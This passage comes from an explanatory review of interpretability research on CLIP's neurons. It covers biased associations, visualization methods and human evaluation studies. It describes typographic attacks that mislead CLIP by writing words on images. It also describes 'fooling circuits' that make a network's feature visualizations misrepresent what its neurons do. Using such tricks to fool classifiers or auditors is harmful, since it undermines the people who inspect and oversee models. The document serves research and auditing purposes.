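The overlap may remain from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the written words apart. The words might also still be hard to distinguish in some cases, such as when the lettering is very large. Or sharing a neuron might be an efficient way to store more concepts than there are neurons, as the superposition hypothesis proposes.

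The similar spellings in conjoined neurons may also be a coincidence. A CLIP neuron has so many facets that two unrelated concepts will sometimes share a few letters by chance. Goh and colleagues do not rule this out. Doing so would require comparing how often the subjects of polysemantic neurons have similar spellings with how often random pairs of subjects do. With only a few examples, the spelling explanation remains a reasonable guess.

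### Biased associations

Because a neuron can respond broadly enough to connect a face with a name, it can also connect a group of people with a stereotype. One neuron responds to pictures of the words "Terrorism", "Attack" and "Horror", and to "Islam", "Allah" and "Muslim". OpenAI reported a Middle East neuron (1895) associated with terrorism and an immigration neuron (395) that responds to Latin America. Neuron 1257 responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas, a confusion that had already caused offence in other companies' photo-tagging software.

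Africa also gets comparatively little detail in RN50x4. The network has neurons for three African regions, which surprised Goh and colleagues because they had feared it would have a single neuron for the whole continent. But these neurons make up only about 4% of the region neurons, while Africa has about 20% of the world's land and 15% of its people. The network may still represent individual African countries through combinations of neurons.

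The researchers collected more than 400 images that activated the East Africa neuron to different degrees and labelled them without seeing the activations. The strongest responses were mostly to flags, country names and other national symbols. Medium responses, which are far more common, were mostly to people of African descent. Because an optimized image is designed to produce the strongest response, it could suggest that the neuron responds mainly to flags, even though it responds more often to people of African descent.

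A biased neuron does not prove that the model's output is biased, and it might even help in some cases. For example, a neuron for hate speech could let the model match a hateful picture with a caption that condemns it. The analysis of emotion words gives more reason for concern, because it looks at which neurons raise a caption's score. The combination of neurons for "accepted" included an LGBT neuron, the one for "confident" included a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" included a neuron for Asian culture. The researchers checked only the top neuron in each combination on the real model, and that may not be the sensitive one.

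### Topics or grandmothers

Goh and colleagues interpret these neurons as "the visual version of a topic feature". In language processing, a topic feature measures how strongly a text concerns a subject. A baseball feature, for instance, would be high for "pitcher" and "inning" as well as "baseball". They expect CLIP's text encoder to learn such features from captions. Because training rewards the two encoders for producing matching vectors, either the text encoder has to lose these features or the image encoder has to develop visual counterparts.

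Another interpretation is that these are "grandmother neurons", a neuroscience term for hypothetical brain cells that each respond only to one complex thing, such as a person's grandmother. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* (2021), the idea dates from the 1960s. Goh and colleagues reject the comparison because CLIP's neurons also respond, more weakly, to associated things. A Barack Obama neuron responds to Michelle Obama, and a morning neuron to breakfast. Some neurons also have something like an opposite. For example, the activation of a "mental illness" neuron, measured before the ReLU, is most negative for exercise, sports and music events. A cell reserved for one person should not behave like this, but topic features do. The researchers also avoid the term "concept neuron" because they think it would encourage people to read too much into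 the results.

The human cells may not fit the grandmother-cell description either. Quian Quiroga and colleagues explicitly did not claim that each cell codes for only one thing, and some of their units responded to two different people. They also found pictures that activated a cell in short sessions with only about 90 images, which would be very unlikely if each cell responded to only one of the thousands of subjects a person can recognize. Discover (2009) reported a later estimate by Quian Quiroga that each of these neurons responds to a few dozen images.

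The most famous of these cells fired for pictures of Jennifer Aniston, but *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition* notes that it also fired for Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in the television series *Friends*. This makes the resemblance to CLIP closer, because Goh and colleagues found no Jennifer Aniston neuron in CLIP but did find a *Friends* neuron that responds to her. If researchers had tested that neuron with only 90 pictures, they might well have named it after Aniston.

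*An extension of the localist representation theory* still defends grandmother cells and argues that the brain uses them widely. It cites a neuron that fired for Oprah Winfrey's picture, written name and spoken name, and less strongly for the actress Whoopi Goldberg. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether a cell can stand for one person if it also responds weakly to another. The answer matters less for CLIP, because researchers can measure a neuron's response to any number of images.

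"Multimodal" also has a broader meaning in the brain, where a neuron can respond to spoken names and smells as well as images. *Single-neuron representations of odours in the human brain* (2024) describes a neuron in the amygdala that responded to a picture of a banana, its smell and its written name. CLIP's image encoder takes only images as input, so every facet of its neurons is a kind of picture.

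*Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus* (2022) later tested this comparison with brain scans, measuring how well different networks account for activity in the hippocampus, one of the regions where the human cells were found. The method checks whether pictures that produce similar brain activity also produce similar activations in a network. Networks trained on more than one kind of data, including CLIP, consistently did better than purely visual ones. This supports a resemblance between populations of neurons, but it doesn't show that a single CLIP neuron works like a single brain cell.

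### Later studies of CLIP's ResNets

Since 2021, most attempts to re-examine these neurons have relied on real images and text. *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* (2024) used a million web images to automatically label 512 of the 2,048 neurons in the last layer of CLIP's smaller RN50. An older method, MILAN, had labelled 168 of the same neurons simply "text". The newer method gave more specific concepts, which shows how much a neuron's label depends on the labelling method. The more specific labels also fit the 2021 account, in which a neuron that responds to writing usually responds to writing about something in particular.

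In *Color in Visual-Language Models*, Arias, Baldrich and Vanrell (2025) studied neurons below the last layer, which the 2021 work had hardly examined. They made 495,000 pictures of colour names, with the letters and background in two different colours, neither matching the word. For each neuron, they took the pictures with the strongest responses and calculated what share of the total activation came from pictures with a given colour. If the top three activations were 5, 3 and 2, and the first two pictures contained red letters, the share for red letters would be 8/10.

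Arias and colleagues called a neuron multimodal if it had a high share for the same colour as a word, as the colour of lettering and as the colour of a background. Some of these neurons were in shallower layers, which suggests that the network can connect a simple property with its name well before the last layer. Some of the matches could be accidental, because with only 11 colours, a neuron that preferred one colour and, independently, one colour word would match about once in 11 cases. They also wrongly state that CLIP's image encoder was first trained on ImageNet, when OpenAI trained it from scratch. This mistake affects how they explain some of their results, but not the measurement of these neurons.

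Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, studied the last layer of two larger ResNets, RN50x16 and RN50x64. They asked what a neuron contributes to the final image vector. The caption search of 2021 had assigned each neuron one fixed direction by ignoring the effects of attention pooling. But the pooling layer has several heads, 48 in RN50x16, and each head weights the positions in the image differently. The contribution of neuron n through head h is

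(Σᵢ aᵢʰ zᵢⁿ) wⁿʰ

where zᵢⁿ is the neuron's activation at position i, aᵢʰ is the weight that the head gives to this position, and wⁿʰ is a learned vector. The sum in brackets is a single number, so a neuron always pushes the output along the same line through any one head. Its total contribution, however, can change direction from image to image.

Suppose two heads have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a neuron has an activation of 10 at one position and zero elsewhere. If the first head gives that position a weight of 0.3 and the second gives it a weight of zero, the neuron adds (3, 0) to the output. In another image, the first head might give the position a weight of zero and the second a weight of 0.2, and the same neuron would add (0, 2). These two vectors would match very different captions.

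Bu and Gandelsman replaced each neuron's contribution in RN50x16 with its best approximation along a single direction. Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 70.7% to 66.9%. With four directions per neuron, it was 70.0%. One direction captures most of each neuron's contribution to this task, so the 2021 simplification was reasonable, though not exact.

Separating the heads can also split a neuron's subject into narrower ones. Neuron 624 of RN50x16 responds most to butterflies, but through head 21 its largest contributions come from images of clothing with butterflies on it. Bu and Gandelsman found several such sub-concepts in each of the six neurons they inspected. They drew these six at random from 30 neurons that matched some English word well, so the result may not hold for neurons without a clear match. Some neuron-head pairs were still polysemantic.

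None of these studies repeats the 2021 survey on RN50x4 itself. In an August 2025 thesis, Bocini studies ten highly selective neurons from that model's last block. Bocini argues that selectivity alone doesn't show that someone understands a neuron, and so combines it with three other measures: the neuron's effect on the model's output, the stability of its response when noise or a mosaic pattern disturbs the image, and agreement with human judgement. Because Bocini chose the ten neurons for their selectivity, their scores can be used to test the best cases from 2021 but can't replace the estimate that 76% of the layer is interpretable.

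## Do the optimized images describe the neurons correctly?

A label such as "Donald Trump neuron" is a claim about which images activate a neuron. It can be right even if the neuron has little effect on how CLIP matches images with captions. Even when a neuron has a large effect, its optimized image can fail to help people predict which photographs will activate it. So there are three things to test: what the neuron responds to, how it affects the model's output, and whether its optimized image helps people predict its responses.

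### Labelling images by activation level

Optimized images and top dataset examples both show what triggers a neuron's strongest responses, which are also its rarest. For three neurons, Goh and colleagues examined the weaker responses too. They divided the range from the most negative to the most positive activation into equal intervals and drew the same number of images from each. Filling the outermost intervals took millions of images. A person then sorted the sampled images into categories without seeing the activations. This gave an estimate of how likely an image with a given activation is to show a given subject.

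Researchers labelled about 650 images for the Trump neuron and measured its activation in standard deviations from zero, because the raw numbers have no natural scale. Above 30 standard deviations, more than 90% of the images were related to Trump. (Neuron activations have much thicker tails than a normal distribution, where such values would practically never occur.) The label "Trump" therefore describes the neuron's strongest responses well.

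This result doesn't show how many pictures of Trump the neuron misses. Suppose 1,000 of a million images show him, and 200 of these activate the neuron strongly, along with ten other images. Then 95% of the strongly activating images show Trump. The other 800 pictures of him would be scattered among almost a million images with activations near zero, so a sample of 50 from that interval would probably contain none of them.

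Goh and colleagues therefore also chose photographs by subject and measured how strongly each activated the neuron. They searched Google Images for various people "giving a speech at a microphone" and kept the photographs that clearly showed the person's face. Because the scene was the same for everyone, it couldn't explain the differences in activation between people. Trump's photographs produced the strongest response, while those of people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon, produced weaker ones.

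During labelling, the researchers also unexpectedly found that images related to Black and gay rights consistently gave the Trump neuron strongly negative activations. The sample contained only four such images, so they searched for "black rights" and "gay rights" and took the top ten results for each before looking at any activations. Most of these results scored between about −3 and −6 standard deviations. An image optimized to maximize the neuron's activation can't reveal this, because it shows only what raises the activation.

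The same kind of labelling showed that the East Africa neuron responds most strongly to flags but more often to people of African descent. Goh and colleagues suggest that flags are rare but give strong evidence about a region, while any picture of a person gives only weak evidence. The region in the label is also doubtful, because the written word that activates this neuron most is "Ghana", a country in West Africa.

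The third neuron, for mental illness, changes more gradually. Images about mental illness activate it most strongly, and those about common negative emotions such as sadness activate it more weakly.

Nick Cammarata labelled more than 1,500 images for the three neurons. He couldn't see the activations, but he knew what each neuron was supposed to detect, and the categories partly reflected that. The three neurons were also hand-picked, so they show that a neuron's typical responses can differ from its strongest ones, but not how often this happens. Neither an optimized image nor a list of top examples would reveal the difference.

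### Does CLIP use the neurons?

The classifier that used about three neurons per ImageNet class provides indirect evidence. An unrestricted linear classifier on 2,560 neurons would have 2.56 million weights for 1,000 classes, and this one had only about 3,000, so its top-five accuracy of 56.4% means that single neurons carry a lot of usable information. The weights also roughly followed WordNet, the concept hierarchy from which ImageNet takes its categories, although CLIP's training never used WordNet. They also grouped some classes less conventionally, such as those related to water.

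However, the researchers trained this classifier on labelled images and it isn't part of CLIP, so it shows what information the neurons contain, not what CLIP uses to match captions. It also misses much of that information. Another linear classifier, used in a different experiment on the same model, got 74.2% of images right with its first guess alone.

The emotion combinations are closer to CLIP's own computation, because Goh and colleagues derived them from the formula that connects neurons to caption scores. "Bored" came out as a "relaxed" neuron plus a "grumpy" one, and "intimate" as "soft smile" plus "heart" minus "sick". Some of the neurons don't represent emotions. One that mainly responds to jails helps represent "persecuted", and one for the years 2000 to 2012 helps represent "embarrassed".

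In the real model, raising the activation of the top neuron in each combination increased the matching word's score for all 14 emotion words in the researchers' diagrams. If a randomly chosen neuron had an even chance of raising a word's score, all 14 would rise only about once in 16,000 tries. The formula therefore seems to pick out neurons that affect the output.

The test doesn't show that these effects are specific. The researchers do not report how much the scores rose, or whether the scores of other emotion words rose as well. If increasing the "grumpy" neuron's activation raised the scores of "bored", "jealous" and "angry" equally, the neuron couldn't distinguish between them. They also did not test the neurons that count against a word, such as the "sick" neuron for "intimate".

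### Typographic attacks

If CLIP relies on neurons that respond to written words, writing a well-chosen word on an object should change how CLIP classifies it. This is called a typographic attack. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, suggested the test after the team noticed that the model used text to classify images. The researchers first put misleading handwritten labels on everyday objects, and the labels often changed the classification.

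They then automated the attack with a program that wrote a word at the same eight positions on each ImageNet photograph. A linear classifier on top of RN50x4 classified the results. In one example, the classifier's top label for a photograph of a Chihuahua was "Chihuahua", with a probability of 17.5%. With "pizza" written on the photograph eight times, the probability of "pizza" was 83.7% and that of "Chihuahua" was 1.5%.

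Each attack's success rate was measured on 1,000 validation images. An attack succeeded on an image if adding the text changed the classifier's top guess from another class to the target class.

| Written text | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
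| $$$ | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

Goh and colleagues claim in the text that their best attacks succeed 97% of the time, but the highest figure in their table is 95.4%, for "trash". The difference is small, but 95.4% is the better number to cite because it belongs to a specific attack. None of these figures is typical of words in general, because the researchers searched for attacks that worked.

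What the attacks show about neurons depends on how the researchers found the words. They found "trash", "meow" and "$$$" by looking for neurons that seemed sensitive to particular text. For instance, one neuron that responds to piggy banks also responds to "price", "cheap" and "$". In these cases, knowledge about a neuron led to a correct prediction about the model's output. They found "shark" by trying short ImageNet class names, which requires no knowledge of neurons.

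Since "shark" worked better than "$$$", a successful attack is weak evidence that any particular neuron caused it. Many neurons probably respond to a written word, and any of them could change the classification. Suppressing the piggy-bank neuron and checking whether "$$$" still works would be a more direct test, but the researchers do not report one.

Chelsea Voss, who ran these experiments, confirmed that the effect occurs in zero-shot classification as well as with the added linear classifier. The team also tried a version of the Stroop test, in which a colour word appears in a different colour and the task is to name the colour of the letters. People slow down on such words and make more mistakes. CLIP can't slow down, and it had a very high error rate.

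### Can people predict a neuron's responses from its optimized image?

The researchers who labelled CLIP's neurons could combine optimized images with hundreds of other stimuli. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how much people can learn from the optimized images alone.

In each trial, a participant saw two real photographs from ImageNet and had to pick the one that strongly activated a neuron. The other photograph gave the neuron a strongly negative activation. The screen also showed nine reference images with very high activations on one side and nine with very low activations on the other. These references were other real photographs for some participants and, for the rest, images optimized to maximize or minimize the neuron's activation. Participants only had to decide which photograph better matched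 the high-activation references, without naming what the neuron detected.

Guessing gives an average score of 50%, so a score can overstate how often participants knew the answer. If they knew it in 60% of trials and guessed in the others, they would get about 60% + 20% = 80% right. A score of 60% would mean that they knew the answer in only about 20% of trials.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared nine models: GoogLeNet, DenseNet-201, WideResNet-50, ConvNeXt-B, three versions of ResNet-50 and two versions of ViT-B. One ResNet-50 and one ViT-B were CLIP models. Another ResNet-50 had been trained to be adversarially robust, meaning less sensitive to small, carefully chosen changes in the image. For each model they selected 84 neurons, choosing a layer at random and then a neuron within it. They collected 30 responses per neuron for each type of reference image. More than 1,900 online workers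 completed over 130,000 trials, of which 76,000 passed checks for problems such as inattention and implausibly fast answers.

The usual settings for making optimized images had been tuned on GoogLeNet, so making comparable images for different models took some care. The program ran at least 2,500 steps for each image and stopped when the gradients no longer shrank. It then searched for the strongest diversity term that still let the optimized images activate the neuron at least as much as any real image did. If an optimized image failed to help, weak activation was therefore not the reason.

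Scores were about 80% for all seven models tested when the reference images were real, and clearly lower when they were optimized. An earlier experiment on GoogLeNet similarly found that optimized images were useful, but no more useful than real ones.

Zimmermann and colleagues show both scores for CLIP's ResNet-50 in a bar chart, without exact numbers. The score with real images was close to the common level of 80%. The score with optimized images was significantly lower than the robust ResNet-50's, which was higher than every other model's except GoogLeNet's. Even for the robust model, real images were far more helpful than optimized ones. Training on images and captions thus did not make the optimized images of a ResNet-50 especially informative.

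Participants were also poor at judging when an optimized image had helped them. Their confident answers were correct more often than their less confident ones for almost all models when the references were real images, but for at most two models when the references were optimized.

#### Less extreme photographs

Choosing between the most and least activating photographs in ImageNet is the easiest version of the task. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the task for the ordinary and the CLIP ResNet-50 with less extreme photographs. In the "medium" version, for example, the strongly activating photograph came from the 99th percentile, so about 1% of the images activated the neuron more. The reference images were as extreme as before.

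Even this small change sharply reduced the scores with real references. With optimized references, the score for the ordinary ResNet-50 fell close to chance. Neurons that were easy to interpret in the first version were not always easy to interpret in the harder ones. This fits the labelling of the East Africa neuron, whose medium and strongest activations had different main causes. However, activations in the GoogLeNet neurons that the researchers checked had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no obvious boundary between two kinds of response.

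#### What the scores mean for CLIP

Goh and colleagues found that 76% of sampled neurons in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNets were interpretable. This seems hard to reconcile with the online workers' results, but the difference in what the two studies measured may explain it. Goh and colleagues could consult many stimuli for each neuron, including written words, and asked whether they could make sense of the neuron, whereas the online workers saw 18 images and had to make a prediction that could be wrong.

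The later study also drew neurons from layers throughout the network, while Goh and colleagues sampled only the last convolutional layer. Zimmermann and colleagues found that later layers tended to be easier to interpret in the CLIP models. The rank correlation between a layer's depth and its average score with real images was 0.39 for CLIP's ResNet-50 and 0.64 for its ViT, compared with 0.16 and 0.26 for the same architectures trained on ImageNet. An average over the whole network may therefore understate how interpretable CLIP's last layers are.

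Because ImageNet covers a narrow range of subjects, an optimized image could correctly show the politician that a neuron detects and still not help anyone choose between two ImageNet photographs if neither shows a politician.

Finally, the task may favour real reference images for a reason unrelated to how well they explain the neuron. Zimmermann and colleagues point out that photographs which activate a feather detector will mostly show birds, with beaks and claws as well as feathers. In their task, the photograph to be identified probably shows a bird too, so a participant who wrongly thinks the neuron detects beaks will usually still choose correctly. An optimized image that shows only feathers doesn't help participants in this way. The gap between the two scores therefore probably exaggerates how much better real images explain a neuron, though this bias doesn't account for people's failure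 to recognize some optimized images.

#### The vision transformers

Participants saw only real reference images for the two ViTs, including CLIP's. Ordinary activation maximization did not produce coherent images for these models. Zimmermann and colleagues also chose not to use Ghiasi and colleagues' method because it adds large-scale noise to the image, which they considered a random search for activating images. When they removed or reduced the noise, the images became unintelligible again. The study therefore provides no evidence on whether optimized images help people predict how the neurons of a CLIP ViT respond. It did find that real images help about as much for this model as for others.

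The experiment cost about $12,000, which makes it hard to repeat for every new model. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) replaced the participants with an automated score that correlates well with the human results, and applied it to 835 models. The accompanying website, *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, reports that models with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to have neurons that are less interpretable on average.

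### How an optimized image can mislead

An optimized image may also be easy to recognize but misrepresent what the neuron responds to. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose optimized images are unrelated to how the neurons respond to photographs.

Their first method adds a small "fooling circuit" to GoogLeNet. Suppose that unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. The researchers train a classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for an optimized one. This is an easy task, because an image that starts as noise looks unlike a photograph at every stage of the optimization. In simplified form, the new unit A then computes

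A = ReLU(D − kE) + ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

where k is a large number, such as 100. For a photograph of feathers with F = 8, D = 1 and E = 1, the first term is ReLU(1 − 100) = 0 and the second is ReLU(8 − 0) = 8, so A responds exactly as F does. During activation maximization, E is 0. The second term becomes ReLU(F − 100), which is zero for ordinary values of F, and the first is simply D. Gradient ascent on A therefore draws a donut, although A ignores donuts in photographs.

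Geirhos and colleagues used copies of this circuit to swap the optimized images of all units in GoogLeNet's last layer. They could also make a unit's optimized image show the Mona Lisa. When they manipulated the whole layer, the network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

The second method needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does, so the researchers added units that respond only to these stronger activations. In a ResNet-50, this made the optimized images of all 512 neurons in one layer look nearly the same, without changing the network's accuracy.

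Nobody has suggested that OpenAI tampered with CLIP in this way. But even in an unmanipulated network, an optimized image can push a neuron far beyond the activations that occur in practice. At such extremes, the network may not behave as it does with photographs.

#### A check on an ordinary network

Geirhos and colleagues looked for a similar problem in an unmodified network, GoogLeNet, by comparing the activations that optimized images and photographs produce in each layer. They optimized images for the output units because each unit is known to represent a particular class. If the optimized image for "cat" shows the features the network uses to recognize cats, it should activate many of the same earlier neurons as photographs of cats do.

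The similarity score was a rank correlation, rescaled so that pairs of photographs average 1 if they show the same class and 0 if they show different classes. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between two cat photographs and 0.3 between a cat photograph and an airplane photograph, an optimized cat image with a correlation of 0.32 to the cat photographs would score (0.32 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.1.

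Throughout the first two thirds of the layers, the optimized images scored close to 0, meaning that the network processed an optimized cat image and a photograph of a cat about as differently as it processed photographs of an airplane and a cat. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes natural images. They accept that simple features such as edges might differ, but they expected the layers that detect object parts to respond similarly.

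For CLIP, this conclusion may be too strict. The Spider-Man neuron responds to photographs, drawings and a written word, which presumably activate very different neurons in the earlier layers. A drawing of Spider-Man might therefore fail the same check when compared with photographs, even though it is a valid example of what the neuron detects. A fair check for CLIP would need to measure how differently the network processes photographs, drawings and words for the same concept, then test whether an optimized image differs from all three by more than they differ from each other.

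#### What a maximum can guarantee

Geirhos and colleagues also ask what someone could in principle learn from an optimized image. They assume the best case, in which a person knows which images maximize and minimize a neuron's activation, and what those two activations are. The person must then predict the activation for some other image.

If a neuron's activation ranges from 0 to 10, a guess of 5 is never off by more than 5. The researchers prove that, for neural networks in general, no method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error. For any prediction method, some possible neuron has the same two extreme images but an activation at least 5 away from the prediction on some image. The person can't even be sure whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum. Better guarantees require strong extra knowledge about the neuron, for instance that its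 activation changes very slowly as the image changes.

The proof concerns the worst possible neuron, though, and the neurons of a trained network may be much more predictable. Real images would also fail the proof's standard, because knowing an arbitrary function's values at a hundred points doesn't restrict its values anywhere else. The two-choice experiment is more informative about actual networks. People did better than chance when both photographs were extreme, but optimized images helped little once the photographs were slightly less extreme. This fits the practical worry behind the proof that knowing a function's peak reveals little about the rest of it.

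Geirhos and colleagues still advise using optimized images to find hypotheses about a neuron, but not to confirm them, and always alongside other evidence, such as real images. They also warn regulators and other outside auditors not to rely on optimized images when someone else has trained the model. Adding real images doesn't completely solve that problem, because someone with access to the model can also manipulate which real images activate a neuron most.

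## Can single neurons of CLIP's ViT encoders be visualized in the same way?

Zimmermann and colleagues got no coherent images from CLIP's ViT with ordinary activation maximization. Ghiasi and colleagues had earlier produced recognizable images for two CLIP ViTs, ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32, by modifying the method and carefully choosing which part of the network to visualize. Their 2022 results are still the main evidence that activation maximization can work on single neurons of a CLIP ViT. But they discuss only five CLIP neurons in any detail, and the evidence for larger models is anecdotal.

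### The method

For an image x, the objective starts from the sum defined earlier for a ViT neuron:

L(x) = Σₚ fₚ(x)

where fₚ is the value of the chosen feed-forward entry at patch p, after the GELU. ViT-B/32 has only 49 patches, because they are twice as wide as those of ViT-B/16.

At each step, the program makes eight randomly altered copies of the current image and adjusts the image to improve the total over all eight:

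x* = argmaxₓ Σₖ [ L(aₖ(x)) − λTV(aₖ(x)) ]

Here aₖ(x) is the k-th copy and TV is its total variation. The published formula has a plus sign before λ, which would reward differences between neighbouring pixels. The text describes the term as a penalty, so the researchers presumably meant a minus sign.

The weight λ is 0.00005, so the penalty is mild. If TV adds up absolute differences and neighbouring pixels differ by 0.1 on average, the penalty for a colour image 224 pixels wide is about 1.5. Raising the neuron's activation by 0.01 at each of the 196 patches would add 1.96, more than offsetting the penalty.

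The program alters each copy in three ways. First, it shifts the image by up to 32 pixels horizontally and vertically. The ViT always cuts its input along the same grid, so the shift keeps the optimized image from depending on exactly where the patch borders fall.

A colour shift then replaces each pixel value x with σx + μ, where μ is drawn at random between −1 and 1 separately for each colour channel, and σ between about 0.37 and 2.72. A value of 0.5 might become 0.7 in one copy (σ = 2, μ = −0.3) and 0.85 in another (σ = 0.5, μ = 0.6). This favours patterns that excite the neuron in many tints and contrasts, but it probably also makes the method worse at showing that a neuron prefers a particular colour.

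The last change, which Ghiasi and colleagues call Gaussian smoothing, adds independent Gaussian noise to every pixel. This smooths the objective rather than the image, because gradient ascent follows the neuron's average response to many slightly different images. Suppose the activation depends on one pixel as x + sin(10x), a steady rise with a fast ripple on top. Averaging over noise with standard deviation s leaves the rise unchanged and multiplies the ripple by exp(−50s²). For s = 0.5, that factor is about 0.000004, so the ripple almost disappears. For s = 0.1, it is 0.61, and without noise the ripple isn't reduced at all.

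The noise starts at s = 0.5 and declines linearly to zero over 400 steps. The learning rate, which controls the size of each step, also declines, from 0.1 to zero. When s reaches 0.1, after 320 steps, the learning rate is already below 0.01, so the program can do little to add the fine patterns that the noise had hidden. Zimmermann and colleagues later rejected the method because of this noise.

Each image took at most 90 seconds on a single graphics card. Even at 90 seconds each, one card could visualize all 36,864 feed-forward neurons of ViT-B/16 in about 38 days, so computing time is not a serious obstacle to a complete survey.

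### Five neurons in CLIP

To interpret each optimized image, Ghiasi and colleagues placed it next to the ImageNet photographs that activated the same neuron most. These are the five CLIP neurons that they discuss:

| Suggested concept | Layer | Optimized image | Top ImageNet photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morbidity | 10 | What resembles skulls and tombstones | Bloody weapons, zombies, skeletons |
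| Music | 10 | A disco ball | Boomboxes, speakers, a record player, a performer |
| "Before and after" or "step-by-step" | 5 | Sharp boundaries | Separate pictures side by side, such as airport views and an iPod being taken apart |
| "From above" | Not stated | A view from a raised position | Views from a raised position |
| Many of one thing | Not stated | A crowd of people | Repeated objects of various kinds |

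They found that ViTs trained only to classify images had neurons that represented single objects or common backgrounds, such as grass with snow. They attribute the broader concepts in CLIP to its training captions, which describe far more than the 1,000 classes of ImageNet and contain adjectives and prepositions as well as nouns.

The photographs suggest that the layer-10 neurons each respond to a broad concept. A boombox and a disco ball look very different, as do a zombie and a bloody weapon, so it would be hard to explain either neuron by a shared shape or texture. Of all the results, these most resemble the topic-like neurons in CLIP's ResNets.

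The optimized images contributed less to the labels than their prominent place in the figures suggests. An optimized image of a disco ball could mean that the neuron detects disco balls, parties or small mirrors, so the label "music" comes from the photographs. The optimized image for the last neuron in the table would have been misleading on its own, because it shows a crowd, which suggests a neuron for people. The photographs suggest that repetition matters more to this neuron than the kind of object. The image and the photographs seem to support the label equally well only for the neuron labeled "from above".

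"Before and after" is the most speculative label. The optimized image shows sharp boundaries, and the photographs consist of separate pictures placed side by side. A neuron that detects only the straight seam between two pictures would produce the same evidence. A test could compare the neuron's activation on pairs that show a change over time with its activation on unrelated pairs in the same layout. If both activated it equally, the label would be wrong. Ghiasi and colleagues present the phrase as an example of what the neuron might detect, and they do not report such a test.

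They also did not repeat the checks that had made the ResNet results convincing. They report no responses to drawings or to pictures of written words, so the morbidity and music neurons have not been shown to meet the 2021 definition of a multimodal neuron. They did not use the text encoder to check whether activating the music neuron makes captions about music more likely.

Ghiasi and colleagues do not say how they found these five neurons among the 73,728 feed-forward neurons in the two models. An appendix shows galleries of optimized images for both models but gives no estimate of how many neurons produce a recognizable image, so the result cannot be compared with the 76% of neurons that Goh and colleagues judged interpretable in their ResNet sample. The captions for the morbidity and music neurons do not specify which of the two CLIP models contains each neuron.

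The claim that classifier ViTs lack such neurons has a similar problem, because Ghiasi and colleagues do not report how many neurons they inspected in either kind of model. Even if someone inspected 300 random neurons in a classifier and found none for a broad concept, the true share could still be as high as about 1%, or roughly 370 of 36,864 neurons.

They took their CLIP weights from timm, a library of trained vision models, without naming the exact version, so it isn't certain who trained them. OpenAI's weights are the most likely, but timm now also hosts CLIP models that other groups trained.

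### Where the method failed

The method did not work well on the parts of the ViT with only 768 entries per token. Ghiasi and colleagues got mostly high-frequency patterns for the keys, queries and values of self-attention. The inputs to the attention layers gave roughly meaningful images in early layers but not in deeper ones.

Images for the same entry of the attention input can also look alike across layers. Because each block adds its output to the token, a high value in one entry can carry over into the next layer. A motif that appears in layer 8 may therefore come from an earlier layer.

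Ghiasi and colleagues suggest that the visualizations fail because too many concepts have to share the 768 entries, as in the superposition hypothesis, whereas the 3,072 entries of the feed-forward layer leave room to separate them. They compare the shared entries to the "multi-modal neurons" of Goh and colleagues. The comparison is confusing, because an entry shared by unrelated concepts is polysemantic, not multimodal.

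Crowding fits the results for the attention inputs, whose images got worse with depth, since deeper layers presumably represent more concepts. It fits the results for the keys, queries and values less well. Ghiasi and colleagues show noisy images for these in both early and deep layers, although early layers should be less crowded.

Another possible reason for the difference is that self-attention uses keys and queries only through their dot products, which stay the same if the same rotation is applied to both. For example, the query (1, 0) and the key (3, 4) have a dot product of 3. Rotating both by 90 degrees gives (0, 1) and (−4, 3), whose dot product is also 3. The network would work just as well after the rotation, even though every entry would mean something different, so there is little reason to expect a single entry to represent a concept. By contrast, GELU acts on each feed-forward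 entry separately, which makes the individual entries matter. Ghiasi and colleagues changed the width and the role of the entries at the same time, so their results don't establish which change made the images clearer.

#### The last block

The feed-forward layer in the final block needs to be considered separately. In earlier blocks, a map of a neuron's activation across the patches usually outlines the relevant part of a photograph, as with the pebbles around the lizard. In the final block, a neuron that responded most to shopping carts was active almost evenly across the image.

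Ghiasi and colleagues studied this change in a ViT-B/16 classifier. The model normally makes its prediction from the class token, and it classified 84.2% of ImageNet images correctly. When they applied the same final classification layer to a single patch token instead, without retraining it, accuracy still averaged 75.8%. So by the end of the network, nearly every patch token contains information about the whole image.

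In another test, they kept the patch tokens and the class token apart until the last block, and the model still reached 78.6%. The class token seems to collect most of its information in that block. This supports the decision to sum a neuron over the patches in the earlier blocks, where the patches hold most of the image's information.

Another problem for CLIP is that the patch activations in the last block's feed-forward layer don't affect the output, because the image vector comes only from the class token and feed-forward layers don't mix tokens. An image optimized for one of this layer's 3,072 neurons therefore maximizes values that CLIP discards. The image may still be informative, because the same weights process the class token, and the experiment by Ghiasi and colleagues suggests that the tokens are similar by then, although they tested a classifier, not CLIP. For the last block,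 maximizing the neuron's value at the class token would be more relevant to how CLIP matches images with captions.

### A random sample in 2025

The most useful later application comes from work on a different problem. Ramtoula, Lajoie and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Features and Where to Find Them*, developed a small network that combines the activations of several large vision models. To illustrate how much these models differ, they applied the 2022 method to five ViTs of the "Base" size:

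- OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/16
- DINOv2, which learned from images without labels
- a classifier trained on ImageNet-21K, a larger version of ImageNet
- MAE, which learned to fill in missing patches
- SAM, which learned to divide images into regions

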